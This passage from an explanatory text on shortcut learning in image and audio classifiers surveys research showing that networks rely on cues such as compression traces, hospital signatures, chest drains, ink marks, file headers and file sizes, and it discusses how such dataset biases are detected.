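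V = √(χ² / (n × min(r − 1, c − 1)))

Here χ² is the sum over all cells of (observed − expected)² / expected, where the expected count is what would occur if the variables were unrelated. In the invented hospital, 550 of 1,000 patients have a portable scan, so the expected counts are 275 portable and 225 fixed scans in each group. The observed counts are 450 and 50 among the sick, and 100 and 400 among the healthy. Each observed count differs from its expected count by 175, so χ² is about 495 and V is about 0.70.

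Real photograph collections have much weaker links. V between compression and category is 0.047 in the standard ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 categories. Even these values overstate the link somewhat, because with so many categories, random variation alone would produce a V of roughly 0.03 in the smaller collection and 0.04 in the larger one. Networks trained on the larger collection encoded more about camera and processing settings, and their answers depended more on those settings. But the collections also differ in size and content, and the training recipes differed slightly, so this comparison can't establish that the link was the cause.

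The researchers therefore created the link themselves. They combined 11 JPEG quality levels, from 75 to 95, with two kinds of chroma subsampling, which gave 22 settings, and randomly assigned one setting to each ImageNet category. They then recompressed every training picture, using its category's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. This makes V approximately equal to p. They trained a separate ResNet50 from scratch for each value of p.

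The cue alone could not have solved the task. About 45 categories shared each setting, so even at p = 1 a network using only the setting would have been right about 2% of the time. To do better, it had to tell those categories apart by their content.

As p rose, accuracy increased on test pictures that had the same link between setting and category as the training pictures. On the original test pictures, which lacked that link, a weak link in training did no noticeable harm, but a strong one lowered accuracy.

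As p rose, the network also encoded the compression setting more strongly and relied on it more. At p = 0, the probe could barely identify the setting and did worse than on a network trained on the original pictures. At high p, it did much better, and it also improved at identifying resizing, camera make and aperture, none of which the researchers had tied to the categories. Training on one trace apparently makes a network more sensitive to fine pixel patterns in general.

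In all the networks, the early-layer features contained information about the compression setting. This information faded in the deeper layers of the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, but continued to grow in one trained with a strong link between category and compression. At p = 1, the final features separated pictures from two categories by compression, with the categories almost completely mixed. The findings on sensitivity also held for two other network designs, and when the researchers tied categories to 13 levels of resizing instead of compression.

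For captions, *Invisible Shortcuts* used about 40 million pictures with Exif tags from Re-LAION-2B, a large collection of web images. Software sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and exposure times differed between pictures of birds and pictures of kitchens. The researchers built three training sets of 6.4 million pictures each and labelled every picture with its combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and ISO.

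| Training set | How the researchers chose the pictures | V between camera settings and topic |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger link | Only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of settings | 0.396 |
| Baseline | At random | 0.255 |
| Weaker link | Equal numbers of each topic within each combination | 0.166 |

The encoders trained on the stronger link consistently had the highest SPD and the worst general accuracy. Those trained on the weaker link had the best accuracy and tended to have the lowest SPD. MP showed no clear pattern, so a developer who measured only encoding would have missed the difference in reliance. This experiment is less well controlled than the compression experiment because choosing pictures by topic also changed the mix of subjects somewhat, which could explain part of the difference in general accuracy.

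Training on generated images doesn't avoid the problem. *Invisible Shortcuts* also trained networks on generated images of the ImageNet categories, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG setting. The MP for compression was still 29.9%, well above chance, possibly because the generator had reproduced traces from its training photographs. Sensitivity to traces helps networks recognise generated images. The networks trained with a strong link between compression and category were better at this than the one trained on ordinary ImageNet.

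### Which hospital took the X-ray

The researchers created the link between trace and answer in the compression experiment, but such a link also arises when hospitals treat different patients. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in an Indiana network. Part of the gap came from labelling, because the software that processed Mount Sinai's reports also counted cases where the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

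A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from both hospitals. Ranking those patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861. The network's AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH.

The pooled score can exceed both separate scores because the AUC is the share of pairs, each with one sick and one healthy patient, that the network ranks correctly. Based on the published rates, roughly 73% of the pairs in the pooled test combine a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't. A network that recognises the hospital can rank all of these correctly without finding any pneumonia. If it did so, and ranked same-hospital pairs only as well as its separate scores suggest, the pooled AUC would be about 0.93, almost exactly what Zech and colleagues measured.

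In Indiana the same network scored 0.815, about the same as at Mount Sinai. The pooled score of 0.931 was misleading and made the Indiana result look like a failure to generalise. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

Zech and colleagues found better evidence that the cue does harm by varying how pneumonia rates differed between the two sites. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and kept the overall rate at 5% in each group.

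| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the hospital was useless as a cue, and the network did about equally well in both tests. The networks trained on the four unequal groups all scored better at the original hospitals and worse in Indiana. The Indiana estimates are imprecise, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but one would expect this pattern if the networks had learned to recognize the hospital at the expense of the disease.

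A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal token that Geirhos and colleagues describe was a strong clue, but cropping it out would not have hidden the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% confidence. The clues presumably included traces of image processing and compression as well as visible objects.

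Training on data from one hospital doesn't remove the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable machines from different manufacturers, and a network identified which of the two departments an X-ray came from without error. Among patients with portable X-rays, 41.1% of those on the wards and 32.8% of those in the emergency department had pneumonia.

### Beer, beans and knees

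Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a person avoided beer or refried beans. They used a small standard network and, according to Food Manufacturing's *AI Thought Knee X-rays Show if You Drink Beer*, more than 25,000 images. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The networks could also predict the year of an X-ray. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the researchers tried to remove cues such as equipment and clinical site, but had only marginal success because the networks used other patterns instead.

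A successful prediction of this kind is evidence that the images contain something associated with beer drinking among the people in the dataset, but it doesn't show that beer changes the knee or identify the cue. The cue could be the scanner, since clinics in different regions use different machines and serve people with different diets. It could also be anatomy. Men drink more beer than women on average and have larger knees, so the network could have learned a real physical difference without learning anything useful about beer. The result for beans, at 0.63, is also fairly weak.

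The experiment doesn't show that a network trained to detect arthritis in the same X-rays would use the same cues. Hill and his colleagues acknowledge this, writing that their result "merely establishes potential". Arthritis visibly changes the joint, so a network can learn to detect it from those changes, whereas a network trained to predict beer drinking has only indirect clues.

The absurd prediction is most useful for judging surprising medical claims. Suppose a team reports that knee X-rays from the same collection predict a future heart attack with an AUC of 0.70. A network reached 0.73 for beer, which has no plausible effect on the image, so the score alone is poor evidence of a new link between knees and hearts. The team would have to show that the prediction holds on a test set matched for age, sex, clinic and machine, and preferably also at clinics that supplied no training data.

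### Signatures in medical foundation models

A *foundation model* is a network that developers train on a large, varied dataset so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found clear hospital signatures in such models, although broad training might be expected to make them insensitive to which hospital an image came from.

Most of the evidence comes from pathology, where the models process scans of stained tissue. Laboratories prepare, stain and scan their slides differently. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) warns that a classifier can use the stain or the scanner as a shortcut if one institution contributes mostly malignant tissue and another mostly benign.

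*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that the features of ten models identified the medical centre more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, nine of the ten identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy. The models also appeared to rely on the centre, since when a classifier got the cancer type wrong, the error was traceable to images of other cancers from the same centre.

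The study of ten models introduced a *robustness index*, which compares how strongly biology and medical centre determine which images have similar features. Only Virchow2 scored above 1.0, meaning that biology had more influence than medical centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also reports that Kömen and colleagues compared 20 models and found robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877, with no model fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.692). However, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study in which neither model size nor the scale of pretraining reliably predicted robustness. The two findings may not conflict, because Kömen and colleagues compared whole medical centres, while the other study scanned the same slides on different devices.

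Scanning the same slide on several machines isolates the scanner's effect better than comparing centres, which also differ in their patients and laboratory methods. *SCORPION* (2025) provides 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites a study of identical slides in which the AUC remained largely stable across scanners but *calibration* (how well the predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) shifted. This can happen if a scanner adds roughly the same amount to every patient's score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But adding 1 to the log-odds turns a 30% probability of cancer into 54%, which could change the patient's treatment.

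*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) found signs of such a constant offset in images of blood cells. It tested 11 encoders with a linear probe, which identified the scanner (out of four) at least as accurately as the type of white blood cell (out of five). The probe identified the scanner so accurately for every encoder that its accuracy did not predict which encoders would hold up on other datasets (the correlation was about −0.09).

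The signature may be present even without pretraining. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) compared three brain scan networks with the same design. One had learned from about 41,000 brain scans, one had learned from CT scans, and one was untrained, with random weights. As the title states, a probe can identify the site even before pretraining. The differences between sites are already in the pixels, and a random network can pass on enough of them for a probe to find. An untrained network is therefore a useful control for claims that a model has *learned* to recognise hospitals.

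Few studies would reveal whether a model depended on such a signature. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models to medical images. Only 173 (24.5%) had confirmed validation on independent outside data, and 10 reported anything about calibration or uncertainty.

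## Visible marks and devices in medical images

Scanner traces are hard to see, but many other shortcut cues are visible. A chest X-ray may show a tube, a pacemaker, the hospital's name or a letter marking the patient's left side, and a picture of a mole may show ink or a ruler. Doctors don't count these as signs of disease, but a network trained only on pictures and diagnoses isn't taught to make that distinction.

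### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air getting between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain shows up on every X-ray taken while it is in place, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" in a hospital's archive also show a drain.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a standard convolutional network trained on ChestX-ray14, the NIH's public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the network's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then checked the pneumothorax cases in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The network's overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with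 a drain and 0.77 for those without.

The network therefore did worst on patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who needed it most because the condition can kill without treatment. In an emergency department, where most patients with a collapsed lung don't have a drain yet, 0.77 would be a better guide to the network's performance than 0.87.

The drain may not explain the whole gap, because doctors tend to drain large pneumothoraces and leave small ones alone, and small ones are harder to see. Detection rates can differ between groups even without a shortcut. The Adelaide hip fracture detector, whose AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching, found 98.1% of all fractures in the same study but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Measuring the drain's own effect would require comparing the same X-ray with and without it.

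Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find such subgroups automatically. They clustered the pneumothorax X-rays by the network's internal features and compared clusters with high and low error rates. Only 17% of the X-rays in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The same method failed to separate the known subgroups in a collection of bone X-rays, so it can help a human reviewer but not replace one. Labeling the drains may not require a radiologist, since *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) published drain labels by non-experts for part of CheXpert, a chest X-ray collection from Stanford.

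### Ink and rulers beside moles

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. If marked moles in the training pictures are more often melanomas, a network can learn to treat the ink as a sign of cancer. A ruler in the picture could become a similar cue, because doctors are more likely to measure a mole that worries them.

The effect of ink is easy to test directly, because a doctor can photograph a mole before and after marking it. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, did this with 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. They used a network trained on more than 120,000 images and approved as a medical device in Europe. They also cropped the pictures by hand to remove the ink.

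| Pictures | Melanomas found (of 23) | False alarms (of 107 harmless moles) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked with ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms, but the AUC fell by less than 0.05. The ink raised the scores of both harmless moles and melanomas, so many harmless moles crossed the alarm threshold while their ranking relative to melanomas, which the AUC measures, barely changed.

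This is stronger evidence than the comparison of drains, because the moles were the same in both sets of pictures. It shows that the network relied on the ink, but not how it learned to. Winkler and colleagues suggest that marked melanomas were overrepresented in the training data. Cropped pictures also produced fewer false alarms than unmarked ones, so the ink was not the only problem. Other things around the mole may have caused errors, or the network may have worked better when the mole filled the frame.

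### Side markers and hospital text

Radiographers place a small letter on an X-ray to show which side is left or right, and some hospitals add their name or other text. The style and position of these marks vary between hospitals, so they can reveal which hospital took the image, as the metal token did in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues.

Source and diagnosis were most closely linked early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when some developers took all their X-rays of infected patients from one collection and all the others from another. Anything that distinguished the two collections then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee at the University of Washington called this *worst-case confounding*. According to the university's Allen School (2021), they trained networks on a dataset like those in published papers, then tested them on held-out images from the same dataset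 and on a second dataset that stood in for new hospitals. Performance remained high on the first test, but accuracy fell by half on the second. That figure probably describes the margin above chance, because half of a high accuracy would be no better than guessing.

The researchers also trained networks on the second dataset. Its images came from a single region, which should have made shortcuts less likely, but performance on outside images dropped in much the same way. Heat maps, which colour each part of an image by its influence on the output, highlighted side markers, image corners and the diaphragm as well as the lungs, and sometimes instead of them. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of models and swapped text markers between X-rays. Swapping the markers changed the models' output,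 which is direct evidence that the models relied on them.

*How intra-source imbalanced datasets impact the performance of deep learning* trained networks on two COVID-19 image collections, with the lungs either visible or hidden. With the lungs hidden, the AUC stayed above 0.99 on Qata-COV19, but performance fell sharply on BIMCV. The network trained on the original BIMCV images could also classify Qata-COV19 images, but the one trained on Qata-COV19 failed on BIMCV images, so the collection with the near-perfect score was less useful for training. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* later retested published models on data from several hospitals, and its results contradicted the original reports, many of which had given AUCs above 0.90.

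A network can learn to rely on such a mark without doing any worse on images that lack it. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, assigned a symbol to each of five findings and stamped the symbols on chest X-rays. In training, 81% of the images carried the symbols for the findings the patient had, 9% carried the symbols for the findings the patient did not have, and 10% carried none. On unmarked test images, the network had an average AUC of 0.872, compared with 0.866 for a network trained without the symbols. Stamping the symbol on the X-rays of every patient with the finding raised the AUC to 1.000, while stamping it on those of every patient without the finding lowered it to 0.001. The network could detect disease without the symbols, but it relied almost entirely on them when they were present.

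Further training on roughly 2,200 unmarked X-rays barely weakened this reliance, raising the AUC with misleading symbols only to 0.012. A network that had first learned to match X-rays to radiologists' reports reached 0.648 after the same further training. Palepu and Beam attribute the difference to the reports, which describe an image in more detail than yes-or-no labels do. Learning from text doesn't always protect against shortcuts, though, since the caption-trained encoders in the previous section were among the most sensitive to compression.

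Even an image's orientation can be a cue. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) trained networks on breast MRI slices in which all those with a tumour had one orientation and all those without had the other. Accuracy was 100% on validation slices with the same pattern but 52% on test slices without it, compared with about 80% on test slices after ordinary training. Tying the label to the scanner's field strength had a similar effect. But when the label was tied to the patient's ethnicity, test accuracy was still above 70%, so a perfect association in the training data doesn't always make a network ignore the tissue.

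### Hiding the part that matters

All these experiments began with a suspected cue. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) instead hid the part of the image where the disease should be and checked whether a network could still find the disease. They used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and five findings, including pneumonia, pneumothorax and *effusion* (fluid around the lungs). They trained separate networks on the whole image, the lungs alone and everything except the lungs. The masks followed either the exact outline of the lungs or a rectangle around them, which covers much more of the image.

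Every network did well on images masked in the same way as its training images. The AUC for effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93 under every kind of masking. For pneumonia, a network trained on images with the inside of the rectangle hidden still had an AUC of 0.74. Birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam together gave an AUC of only 0.60, so the area outside the rectangle must have contained other information. Networks trained on whole images also did better when the researchers hid the lungs than when they showed only the lungs.

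Some of this could be legitimate, because the exact outline leaves the heart visible and fluid can collect outside it. Showing only the lungs also produces an image unlike anything in the training data, which could lower the score by itself. Sourget and colleagues therefore gave 75 images with different kinds of masking to a radiology resident with five years' experience. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two of them. The test was small, with one reader and 35 cases, but the result makes it unlikely that the networks were using ordinary signs of disease. On X-rays from another dataset, ChestX-ray14, the networks trained on images without lungs scored only 0.51 to 0.63, which is consistent with their cues being specific to PadChest. But the networks trained on whole images also did poorly, at 0.56 to 0.72.

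The glaucoma results looked much better. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The disc has a hollow called the cup, which is a warning sign if it is large relative to the disc. The researchers used Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, and trained and tested a network on each kind of masking.

| Visible part of the photograph | AUC for glaucoma |
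|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Optic disc only, exact outline | 0.78 |
| Optic disc only, rectangle | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc, exact outline | 0.58 |
| Everything except the disc, rectangle | 0.44 |

The networks did poorly when the disc was hidden, which suggests they were using the right part of the eye. But disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, and a network could use it without comparing the disc with the cup. To test this, Sourget and colleagues took the network trained on the disc alone and slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma photographs only. The AUC rose to 1.0 and stayed there as they enlarged the area further.

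This shortcut was harder to detect because the cue was inside the region that doctors use, so hiding that region removed both the cue and the evidence. The follow-up test isn't conclusive because the researchers enlarged the visible area rather than the disc itself, and the extra ring of tissue could also have affected the network. If the network relies on disc size, it could perform worse for some populations, because typical disc sizes differ between them. Clinicians can make a similar mistake, calling small discs healthy and large ones diseased.

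### Why heat maps can mislead

A heat map shows which pixels influenced a network's output, but not which property of those pixels mattered. One heat map of a glaucoma photograph highlighted the optic disc, as a doctor would hope, but it would look much the same whether the network was comparing the cup with the disc or responding only to the disc's size. Similarly, a chest drain often lies over the collapsed lung, so highlighting that area doesn't show which of the two the network used. Cues spread over the whole image, such as scanner noise, have no particular location to highlight.

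Heat maps are better at exposing cues that lie where there should be no evidence. They highlighted the ink in the study by Winkler and colleagues and the side markers on the COVID-19 X-rays. But people still have to act on what the maps show. *Attention Consistent Longitudinal Medical Visual Question Answering Guided by Vision Foundation Models* (2026) describes a model whose highlighted areas included points outside the anatomy. Its developers acknowledge that the model may be using these points as a shortcut, but argue that showing the highlighted areas can increase doctors' trust.

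Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured whether a plausible map means that the answer is likely to be right. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer design, on ChestX-ray14. They then evaluated 303,768 decisions per model on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each map they calculated

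E = share of the highlighting inside the chest / share of the image that the chest occupies

If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 96% of the highlighting, E is 1.6 (96/60). For the convolutional network, median E was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and false alarms. At the NIH, using E to separate correct from false alarms gave an AUC of 0.484, slightly worse than chance. The model's own confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the alarm threshold, gave an AUC of 0.646. Adding E to a confidence-based error detector never raised its AUC by more than 0.011. In Hanoi, correct alarms tended to have a higher E than false alarms, the opposite of the slight tendency at the NIH, so including E made a detector calibrated at the NIH perform worse in Hanoi.

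The mathematics of a common kind of heat map, the class activation map, helps to explain this. In many convolutional networks, the last step averages the features over all positions in the image and computes a weighted sum. The map M for a diagnosis then satisfies

sum of M over all positions = number of positions × (z − b)

where z is the network's score for the diagnosis and b is a constant. The map spreads the score over the image, so it isn't an independent check on the answer. A confident false alarm needs strong apparent evidence somewhere, and that evidence is usually in the chest. The transformer doesn't have this structure, but its maps were no more useful for detecting false alarms. Chapagai and colleagues tested only whether the highlighting fell within the chest, and a more detailed measure might do better.

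### Adding a disease to an X-ray

The drain, ink and early COVID-19 results come from classifiers from roughly 2017 to 2021 and are little evidence of how often current systems fail. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Ark+ and ElixrB, two foundation models for chest X-rays. RoentMod is an image generator that takes a real X-ray and a short text prompt and produces a synthetic version with the requested finding. If a counterfactual edit that adds a lung mass also raises a tested model's predicted probability of a hernia, that model may be using the mass as a shortcut.

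The researchers first checked the edits. Two radiologists judged about 93% of 800 synthetic X-rays realistic. For six of eight findings, 89% to 99% of the edited images contained what the prompt specified. The edits succeeded less often for the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, and the researchers dropped those findings.

They then added one finding at a time to X-rays that had none and recorded how far each model's predictions moved within its usual range of scores. All four models raised their predictions for findings other than the one they intended to add. Ark+ did so least, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. ElixrB's predictions of pneumonia and of fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 points.

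Some of these increases were probably correct. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images that were supposed to show only fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other findings. Heart failure often causes both an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, so the generator had reproduced a real association. The generator may also have made changes that no radiologist can see. The size of the shortcut effect is therefore uncertain, though an enlarged heart is unlikely to explain why the predicted chance of a hernia rose.

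Cooke and colleagues also trained a classifier on real NIH X-rays together with edited copies and compared it with an existing classifier trained only on real NIH X-rays. In the NIH test set, the AUC rose from 0.766 to 0.901 for fluid in the lungs and from 0.678 to 0.746 for pneumonia. In PadChest, which neither the classifier nor the generator was trained on, the AUC rose for five of the six findings, by about 0.01 to 0.11. The two classifiers differed in more than the edited images, so removing shortcuts may not account for the whole gain.

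Ark+ used some shortcuts but had learned from much more data, and it still did better on PadChest for five of the six findings. The retrained classifier relied much less on unrelated findings, but it picked up a new cue from the edited images. Each edited image had exactly one added finding, and the classifier tended to underestimate the chance of a second disease when one was already present.

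## File headers, record numbers and silence

The retrained chest X-ray classifier learned its new cue from how the researchers had built their training set. Ordinary datasets contain similar cues by accident. A team that needs images of both sick and healthy patients may collect them from different places, such as a cancer clinic and a screening programme. The clinic may crop its images, while the screening programme saves them at full size using different software. Collections of *deepfakes* (realistic fake video or speech) are especially prone to this, because people often make a fake by altering a real video and saving it again, which adds an extra round of processing.

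Such a difference can survive in the file's *header*, which records properties such as width and height, or in the file's size, name or place in a list. A network that receives only pixels can't read a file name, but it may still pick up the image's original size, because shrinking a large image leaves a different texture from shrinking a small one. A multimodal model may also receive a table that still contains the record number. Checking for these cues takes little compute, because a cue-only baseline on file data needs no image model.

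### Mammograms sorted by image size

Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, ran such baselines on six public mammography datasets. They call each baseline a control. It tries to predict the diagnosis from information that should have nothing to do with it:

- *Geometry* uses the image's width, height, megapixels and aspect ratio.
- *Texture* uses four statistics of the whole image after resizing: two measures of sharpness, the spread of brightness and the contrast range.
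- *Batch* uses only the part of the collection that the image belongs to.
- *Identifier order* uses only the serial number in the patient's identifier.

Every control uses the same classifier, gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. The researchers left it at its default settings so that nobody could accuse them of tuning the test to make datasets fail. A control should have an AUC of about 0.50. If the AUC exceeds 0.60, the project stops and someone investigates the data before training any model.

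The 0.60 limit is a convention, not a significance test. It corresponds to a small effect, a gap of 0.36 standard deviations between the averages of the two classes. Among controls that scored near chance, though, the AUC had a standard deviation of at most 0.022 between random splits of the data, so 0.60 is well above chance relative to that variation. The team also measured how well age alone predicts cancer but never stopped a project because of the result, since age is a real risk factor.

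The clearest failure was KAU-BCMD, a dataset from King Abdulaziz University. Its labels are radiologists' BI-RADS categories, and the controls compared category 1 (negative) with categories 4 and 5 (suspicious). In the team's local copy, the 1,865 negative images came in three sizes. The 102 category 4 images came in two other sizes, and each of the 24 category 5 images had a unique size, so image geometry alone reached an AUC of 1.0000. Images in both classes showed whole breasts, so the small images weren't close-ups of a tumour. Separate export or cropping procedures would produce this pattern, but the researchers don't know how the files were made.

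A public copy on the data-sharing site Kaggle gave an average of 0.979 over 20 random splits. The two classes shared no image size there either. All the errors came from one patient's four suspicious images, which were 1,282 pixels wide. Whenever that patient was in the test data, the training data had no images of this width, so the classifier grouped the four with negatives 1,284 pixels wide.

Resizing every image to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, makes geometry useless as a cue. Texture still reached 0.847 in the public copy and 0.863 in the local one. Toufah and colleagues suggest that resizing can't make up for earlier differences in how the two classes were processed, because it neither restores detail that one class has lost nor adds the other's compression marks. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the compression experiments described earlier.

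The team had planned to use the dataset to compare quantum and classical machine learning. Without the controls, they would have expected every model to score close to 1.0, and they would have reported an impressive and reproducible result for the quantum model.

### A record number that gives the diagnosis

The Chinese Mammography Database (CMMD) failed differently. All of its 5,202 images have the same dimensions, so geometry scored exactly 0.5000. Texture scored 0.628, just over the limit, so the researchers looked for the cause. The database's creators had documented that it has two parts, D1 and D2. In D1, 50.9% of the breasts have cancer, compared with 98.4% in D2.

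Knowing only which part a breast belongs to gives an AUC of 0.775. For a cue with two values, the AUC is the average of two shares, here the share of malignant cases in D2 and the share of benign cases in D1:

(753/1,316 + 544/556) / 2 = (0.572 + 0.978) / 2 = 0.775

Toufah and colleagues therefore kept only D1, which passed both the geometry and texture checks. They later added the identifier-order control and found that the serial number alone predicted cancer in the test set with an AUC of 0.9926. The list of patients, ordered by serial number, contains long runs of the same diagnosis. When the list is divided into tenths, the fifth, sixth and seventh contain no cancers, while the last two are 100% and 98% malignant. A random split scatters the test patients along the list, so most of them have neighbours in the training data with the same diagnosis.

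| Dataset | Geometry | Texture | Batch | Identifier order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAU-BCMD, local copy | 1.000 | 0.863 | not run | not run |
| KAU-BCMD, public copy | 0.979 | 0.847 | not run | not run |
| CMMD, both parts | 0.500 | 0.628 | 0.775 | not run |
| CMMD, D1 only | 0.500 | 0.581 | does not apply | 0.993 |
| CBIS-DDSM, all images | 0.654 | not run | not run | 0.540 |
| INbreast | 0.486 | not run | not run | not run |
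| VinDr-Mammo, 60% of images | 0.573 | not run | not run | not run |

The sixth dataset, M-SYNTH, consists of simulated images and passed the two controls that the team could run on it.

A network trained only on the D1 images can't read the serial number. It might still benefit if, for example, the hospital changed machines partway through the list, but nobody has tested that. The danger is more direct for a multimodal model, which can get the diagnosis from the identifier column if a developer forgets to drop it.

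### What a pass is worth

Passing these controls does not certify that a dataset is free of shortcut cues. D1 passed every test the team had planned and served as their corrected dataset, then failed a test they thought of later. A control can find only the kind of cue that someone thought to look for, and one untuned classifier gives only a lower bound on how much that cue reveals. Some passes are also trivial, such as CMMD's geometry score, because its images did not vary in size.

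The team reports that it made several choices after seeing results. Its internal written protocol fixed the geometry and texture controls and the 0.60 limit before any work on CMMD, but the team had already tested the local KAU-BCMD copy, and that test inspired the protocol. The team made the batch control a reason to stop only after CMMD had failed on texture, and added the identifier-order control after that.

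The decision to judge the average over 20 random splits was also made afterwards, and it affected the verdict for CBIS-DDSM. On the dataset's official splits, geometry scored 0.588 for images of masses and 0.563 for images of calcifications, and both would have passed. The calcification score comes from only 37 test images. The dataset's images are scans of film cropped to the breast, so their size could partly reflect breast size. CBIS-DDSM is therefore a doubtful case, whereas the KAU-BCMD and D1 results are too extreme for the choice of limit to matter.

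All three researchers work for Qanary, a company that develops mammography screening software, and two of them are inventors on a pending patent application for checks of this kind. They therefore have a commercial interest in showing that such checks are needed. They have published their tables and code, but the original scripts behind some early results are lost. Anyone can still check the main KAU-BCMD finding by listing the image sizes in each folder. The team did not measure how much any of these cues inflates the score of an actual cancer detector.

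### File size in deepfake videos

An even simpler control for deepfake videos uses only file size. In *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026) scored each video by its file size, treating larger files as more likely to be fake. On the 1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge dataset, which has more than a million videos, this gave an AUC of 0.70. Longer videos take up more space, so they then divided size by duration, and the AUC rose to 0.91. On FakeAVCeleb, another widely used dataset, the same step raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.86, although that test set had only 140 videos. On a third dataset, DFDC, file size alone gave an AUC of 0.50, which is chance level, so deepfake files are not inherently larger.

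The cue carried over between the datasets. A logistic regression trained on size and duration in 1M-Deepfakes scored 0.85 on FakeAVCeleb, and one trained on FakeAVCeleb scored 0.87 on 1M-Deepfakes. Testing on a second dataset is the usual way to expose a shortcut, but it fails when the makers of both datasets left the same trace.

Astrid and Foteinopoulou don't know what causes the difference. It may come from saving the fakes again, from audio settings or from the complexity of the frames. They also haven't shown that detectors use it. A detector usually receives decoded frames and sound, not the file size, so it would have to pick up traces that the same processing left in them. Researchers could test this by saving every video again with identical settings and checking whether the detectors' scores fall.

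### Silence around the voice

Researchers studying silence as a cue have tested the detectors as well as the data. ASVspoof 2019 is a standard benchmark for distinguishing real speech from speech that a computer has synthesised or converted from another voice. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that the benchmark's real recordings have longer silences at the start and end than its fake ones. Developers of speech synthesisers usually trim silence from their training data, so the synthetic voice tends to start speaking at once.

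Studies of fake speech usually report the *equal error rate*. This is the detector's error rate at the threshold where the share of real recordings it rejects equals the share of fakes it accepts. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector 0%. A small network given only the length of the opening silence reached 15.1%.

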